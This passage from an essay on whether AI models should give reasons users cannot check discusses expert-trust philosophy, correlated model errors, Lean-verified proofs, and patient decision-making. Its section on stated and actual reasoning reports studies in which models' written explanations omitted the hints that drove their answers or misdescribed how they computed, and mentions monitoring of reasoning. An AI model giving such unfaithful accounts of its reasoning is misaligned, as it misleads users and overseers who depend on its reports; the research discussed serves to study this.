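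That conclusion doesn't follow, because users can overrule a bare verdict too. The model compares a user who overrules with one who always accepts, but the developer is choosing whether to give users reasons. Someone who is sure the answer is 90% and hears only "about 9%" may well reject it as a mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that people given bare verdicts reject 20% of correct answers and 30% of errors. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, they would be right 79.5% of the time, compared with 94.55% for the users in the table who saw its reasons. If reasons made people reject correct answers more often than bare verdicts do, hiding them would raise accuracy, so the developer would have to find out which happens. The experiment with Theta suggests that explanations make people overrule less. Reasons can persuade a user to accept a surprising answer, and a better AI's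 surprising answers will more often be right.

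## What are reasons for when the user cannot check them?

An explanation that persuades a doubtful user helps them if the AI is right and harms them if it is wrong. A user who can't check the explanation needs some other way to tell whether the AI is right. The user with the CT scan can hear a detailed description of the texture of their pancreas and still not know whether to believe it. Philosophers studied this problem for human experts long before today's chatbots.

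### Judging an expert from outside

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks how novices can choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming experts themselves. Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who can't find out whether it is true, and exoteric for people who can. Most premises in an expert's argument are esoteric for a novice, who usually can't tell how well they support the conclusion either. Hardwig concluded from such facts that a layperson's trust in experts has to be blind. Goldman disagrees, because novices can have evidence that an expert's reasons are good without having those reasons themselves. He lists five kinds of evidence, and each means something different when the expert is an AI.

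The experts' arguments can help even a novice who can't follow them. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, while her own points go unanswered, the novice may reasonably infer that she knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker signs of expertise, since good debaters and coached witnesses have both. This warning applies to nearly everything the user sees from an assistant. The assistant can fluently answer any objection in seconds, and if the user asks it to argue the opposite case, it will rebut its own earlier points just as fluently.

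Agreement from other experts looks more useful, but it can be worth nothing. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. By Bayes's rule, a novice who learns this should multiply the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H)] ÷ [P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree with X whether X is right or wrong, so the novice learns no more from both than from X alone. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to follow when X is right than when X is wrong. Y's agreement adds something only if Y might have caught X's mistake.

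Checking one AI's answer with another is less informative when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two AIs are each right on about 90% of yes/no questions, and a user has no prior opinion. One AI's answer has 9 to 1 odds of being right. If the two make unrelated mistakes, their agreement raises the odds to 81 to 1. But developers train different models on much of the same text, so their mistakes may overlap. If the second AI gives the same answer as the first in 95% of the cases where the first is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, their agreement raises the odds to only about 14 to 1. Asking the same assistant five times provides still weaker evidence.

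Coady, in *When experts disagree*, thinks that a dependent opinion can add evidence, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary rests on an illegitimate assumption. The choice of whom to follow could be evidence, for example. A hospital that repeats whatever its scan reader reports tells the patient nothing new about this scan. But if the hospital tried six systems and kept the best, its choice of this one is some evidence that the system is good.

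Goldman also treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since the people who award them have judged that the candidate knows the field. Examiners can give a model the same exams as medical students, but a pass means less because the model's training data may have included the questions and it has done none of the clinical work that a medical degree requires. A patient using the model would learn more from specialists who had tested it on similar patients.

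Laypeople can find out an expert's interests more easily than they can assess the expert's knowledge. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An assistant earns no fee, but its developer often runs and publishes the tests of its accuracy. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because the other experts a layperson might consult would have it as well.

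He thinks track records may be the best evidence. It isn't obvious how novices could use them, since they would have to know which past answers were right. He answers that novices can sometimes check later what only experts can judge now. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who can't mend an air conditioner can still tell when it works again. A person who keeps getting such things right, when thousands of answers are possible, must know something the novice doesn't.

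An AI can build up a much longer record than any doctor, but its users see little of it. If an assistant gets ten of a user's 100 questions wrong and the user notices only three of the mistakes, the user will think it is right 97% of the time. Users would also need to check many answers to confirm that an assistant is highly accurate. An assistant that is right 99% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly, so 300 checked answers without a mistake would only just show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its error rate is below 1%. A patient can't run a test that large, though a hospital can. The record also applies to only one version of the model, which the developer may replace within months.

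*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is much more pessimistic than Goldman and argues that philosophers should give up on the problem. That pessimism is reasonable for two witnesses in a trial, since jurors can't look up either one's past successes. There is less reason for it with an AI, because testers can ask it thousands of questions, at least on subjects where someone knows the answers.

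### Pressure to explain

Experts often have to explain themselves to people who can't judge the explanation. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, develops a complaint that the philosopher Onora O'Neill made in 2002, that people who know their words will become public may bend the truth. His argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify what they do to non-experts.
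2. Non-experts can't grasp many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. So experts come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts do and say.

The second step depends partly on skill that nobody can put into words. A good paediatrician may see at a glance from a baby's colour, movement and eye contact together that it needs urgent care, yet have no rule to cite.

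The distortion can go further than O'Neill supposed. When members of the US Congress accused the National Endowment for the Arts of misusing public money, they cited low ticket sales for the plays it funded. Officials facing that charge could keep choosing plays for their merit but report invented reasons, which Nguyen calls deception. They could choose on merit, but only among plays that would sell reasonably well, which he calls limitation. Or they could start choosing plays because they would sell, which he calls guidance, and so stop using their expertise.

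Nguyen gives examples of the damage transparency can do. The website Charity Navigator long scored charities mainly on how little they spent on administration. Donors found this sensible, so charities cut their staff until they worked less well. The US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, so a country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty could look like a failure. Nguyen still thinks experts should explain some things, because secrecy protects the corrupt and the careless. He thinks we have to accept some harm from both transparency and secrecy.

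His subject is human professionals, but a developer puts a model under similar pressure by rewarding it when laypeople like its explanations. The model could learn to attach a plausible story to a conclusion it reached in some other way. It could learn to avoid true conclusions that it can't defend to a layperson, such as a diagnosis that depends on a faint texture. At worst, it could learn to base its conclusions on whatever laypeople find convincing, and read scans less accurately. A developer could prevent the last two problems by training the model's readings only against biopsy results and adding explanations afterwards, but then the explanations might have nothing to do with the readings.

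### Stated and actual reasoning

Models already give explanations of this kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding six and nine and carrying the one.

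*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both did so less often on harder questions.

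These models date from early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything about it. The written steps seem more informative when the model needs them to solve the problem. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models in that situation had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor. Even so, Lack and colleagues concluded in 2026 from the mismatch between what models use and what they write that displayed reasoning doesn't justify the trust people place in it.

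The mismatch matters most to users who can't check an argument. They can learn from an argument only indirectly, as Goldman describes, by treating a good one as a sign of an able reasoner. That inference assumes that the argument is a sample of the thinking that led to the answer. If the model took its answer from a hint, a careful argument shows only that the model is good at writing arguments.

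### Proofs nobody has to understand

Users can sometimes check an AI's answers even when it is far ahead of them. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his method didn't reveal its factors. Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903: 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. They were very hard to find, but anyone can confirm that they are right by multiplying them.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, does something similar for whole proofs. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, whether a person or an AI wrote it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems.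 OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version shortly after the release. The other proofs are in ordinary mathematical prose, and OpenAI acknowledges that some may contain errors. Experts can take months or years to review a major result of this kind, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others.

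Most people couldn't follow any of these proofs, so the expertise gap is about the same for all of them. But someone who has a proof in Lean can run the checker and learn that it is valid without understanding a line of it. The Lean proof is a checkable reason under this report's definition, because the user can test it with a tool. If the proof exists only in prose, the same person has almost no way to check it. A reason can also be uncheckable when the gap is small. An assistant may be only slightly better than its user at predicting next year's exchange rate, but the user still can't test its grounds until the year is over.

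Lean checks only the theorem as written in code, so a person still has to make sure that the code matches the English statement. Techno-Science points out that a formal proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. Even a good mathematician may read one and have no idea why the theorem is true. Few other questions allow this kind of check. No program can confirm a diagnosis of cancer from a scan, for example.

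### Verdicts with a track record

Some people think that as AI systems become more capable than their users, reasons that users can't check turn into rhetoric, so users would do better with a verdict and evidence of how often such verdicts are right. People reasonably took aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. In experiments, an AI's false claims persuaded people about as well as its true ones, which supports this view. The break-even formula also supports it, because it implies that overruling a very reliable AI usually reduces accuracy.

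Under this proposal, the assistant still gives a reason along with its verdict. If it says "this looks like early cancer, and nine in ten of my readings on patients like you turned out to be right", the track record is a reason because it bears on whether the diagnosis is true, though it is a fact about the assistant and not about the pancreas.

The harder problem is how to establish the record. Testers need to know the right answers before they can assess an AI's work, and as its lead grows, nobody else can answer more and more of the questions. People can check some answers by waiting, as with eclipse predictions, or by using software, as with Lean proofs. But when an AI advises a government on how a new tax will affect the economy over 20 years, its record on such questions will come too late to inform the decision. The proposal is therefore strongest for repeated questions with observable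 results, and weakest for some of the questions on which an AI's superiority would matter most.

### Keeping people able to object

Others conclude that reasons matter more as people come to depend on AI. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes reflective knowledge, where people understand the grounds for what they believe, from beliefs that merely come from a reliable source. Societies need both, because nobody can understand everything. But as models perform better, people have less incentive to reason through a task themselves. Each person saves time, but fewer people understand the grounds for their beliefs. Eventually there may be too few people who can notice a model's mistakes, and a smaller supply of well-reasoned human writing for models to learn from.

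Hila accepts that this might correct itself, since a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people new incentives to reason. The argument also assumes that models pass on what people have already worked out, which is harder to maintain if the October manuscripts settle open problems. But Hila thinks people must still be able to explain a model's discovery before it counts as full knowledge, and some mathematicians seem to agree. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that a group whose name means the Association for Human Mathematics called the release of more than 700 files at once a show of power rather than scholarship, and urged a return to science centred on human understanding.

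Giving reasons in every reply may do little to preserve human knowledge, since Churina and colleagues' participants got no lasting gain in judging new claims from the AI's evidence. Hila proposes other measures besides explanations, including guidance from institutions such as libraries and, more controversially, rules built into models to discourage people from skipping the learning. An assistant that made a busy nurse work through a sum to preserve society's stock of knowledge wouldn't be epistemically paternalistic, because it wouldn't be acting for her sake. She could still object that she had asked for the answer, and her employer or the state would need to show why the burden should fall on her.

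The argument from power is stronger. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk considers two usual ways to explain decisions that governments make with algorithms. One is to open the system to inspection, and the other is to give people a counterfactual, such as "you would have got the benefit if you had applied a month earlier". Pamuk argues that both promise to empower people but leave them dependent, and that explanations should instead help the public scrutinise those in power. A claimant given that counterfactual knows to apply earlier next time, but not whether the rule is fair or whether the office applies it to everyone.

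Reasons can therefore protect a user who can't check them, provided that somebody else can. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts came to light within a day of publication. If the company had published only a list of theorems it said were true, nobody could have found a mistake in the proofs. Most people who rely on a theorem will never read its proof, but they benefit because others can. Patients benefit in the same way if radiologists can examine the evidence for a scan reader's readings. This argument requires that the reasons exist and reach people with the skill and independence to challenge them, but not that the assistant explain everything to every patient.

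### Tests and sources instead of arguments

A third group would keep giving reasons but change what kind of reasons they are. In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) share the worry that fluent text looks like knowledge although nobody has verified it, but they think it is a mistake to compare an isolated model with a human who has archives, instruments and critical colleagues. Astronomers can rely on a telescope, even though it doesn't perceive anything as an observer does, because they control how they use it, expose their results to challenge and make someone responsible for interpreting them. Cabitza and Colombo want the same for language models, including outputs whose origins people can inspect and contest.

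For a particular user, this could mean replacing arguments they can't assess with something they can act on:

| Question | What the assistant could give | What the user could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is illness after this positive test? | The count of 1,000 people | Redo the sum |
| Is this theorem true? | A proof in Lean | Run the checker |
| Does this supplement improve memory? | The study, with a note on its size | Read it, or take it to a pharmacist |
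| Does this scan show cancer? | Error rates on similar patients, and who measured them | Ask for a second reader or a biopsy |

The count stays in the table because it is an argument the user can check. If a developer replaced every argument with an error rate, the user would lose that ability.

Users who can't run the test themselves may be able to trust someone who can. Nguyen describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea of a chain of trust. A layperson can't judge a theoretical physicist but can see that bridges stay up. The engineers who build them trust certain materials scientists, who trust certain physicists, and so on, and at each link people know enough about the neighbouring field to judge it. A patient could rely on a scan reader in the same way, through a doctor who trusts the pathologists whose biopsies tested it. Nguyen thinks this is the best people with limited time can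 do, though it leaves them very vulnerable if a link fails.

Outsiders also tend to choose bad tests. Nguyen mentions the popular claim that wine experts are frauds because they can't tell red wine from white by taste. Some red wines are light and some whites are heavy, so the test would seem decisive only to someone who knew little about wine. The experiment behind the claim also used students, not professional tasters. A user who picks an assistant by its score on a famous exam may be making the same mistake. Asking an expert to choose the test helps only if it is the right expert, and Nguyen reports Elijah Millgram's view that even a well-educated specialist can't tell real experts from fake ones in another field. So the user still has to trust whoever chooses the test.

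### Whose decision it is

The disagreement so far is about questions with a factual answer, but people also ask assistants what to do. Suppose the user's scan shows a growth that may become cancer, and they ask whether to have it removed. Using invented figures, of 100 similar people who leave it alone, 90 will be alive in ten years. Of 100 who have the operation, 95 will be alive, but 30 of them will have diabetes, because the surgeon has to take out part of the pancreas. Let *v* stand for how good a life with diabetes would be for this user, where a life without it counts as 1. If they care only about these outcomes, surgery is the better choice when

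65 + 30*v* > 90

which means that *v* has to be above about 0.83. An assistant that replies "have the operation" has assumed that it is. Medical knowledge can't tell it whether this user would agree.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the step from knowing best to being entitled to decide. He breaks the case for rule by the wise, which he opposes, into three claims: there are correct answers to political questions, some people know them better than others, and this knowledge entitles them to rule. He is prepared to grant the first two but rejects the third, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In his view, power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can disagree about who is wise.

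An assistant that only gives advice isn't anyone's boss, so his point doesn't show that it wrongs the user by recommending surgery. But it does show that an AI that predicted survival perfectly would have no more right to settle *v* than one that was often wrong. Because a bare recommendation combines the prediction with the weighing, a user who means to hand over only the prediction may hand over both. If the assistant gives the outcomes separately, the user can take the 90, the 95 and the 30 on trust and still do the weighing, which nobody else can check for them.

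Nguyen makes a similar exception to his own argument. He thinks that experts often understand best what is worth pursuing in their field, but that patients are the experts on their own values. He also discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Using data on people's income and background makes the predictions more accurate but seems to conflict with equality before the law. Machine learning specialists know how to build either version but have no special knowledge of which is fairer. Estlund's question applies fully here because a court's decision binds the offender.

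Users can be wrong about their own values too. Someone who has never had diabetes may imagine it as much worse than it is, and an assistant that has processed thousands of patients' accounts might predict their eventual feelings better than they can. It should then tell them what those patients say, which gives them a reason to weigh against their fears. Using the prediction to choose for them would replace their decision with a forecast of it.

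Some people will still prefer to ask "what would you do?", and choosing whom to trust is part of governing one's own beliefs. The assistant can answer them directly and briefly state the tradeoff: "If you'd accept a fairly high chance of diabetes for a slightly better chance of living, I'd have the operation."
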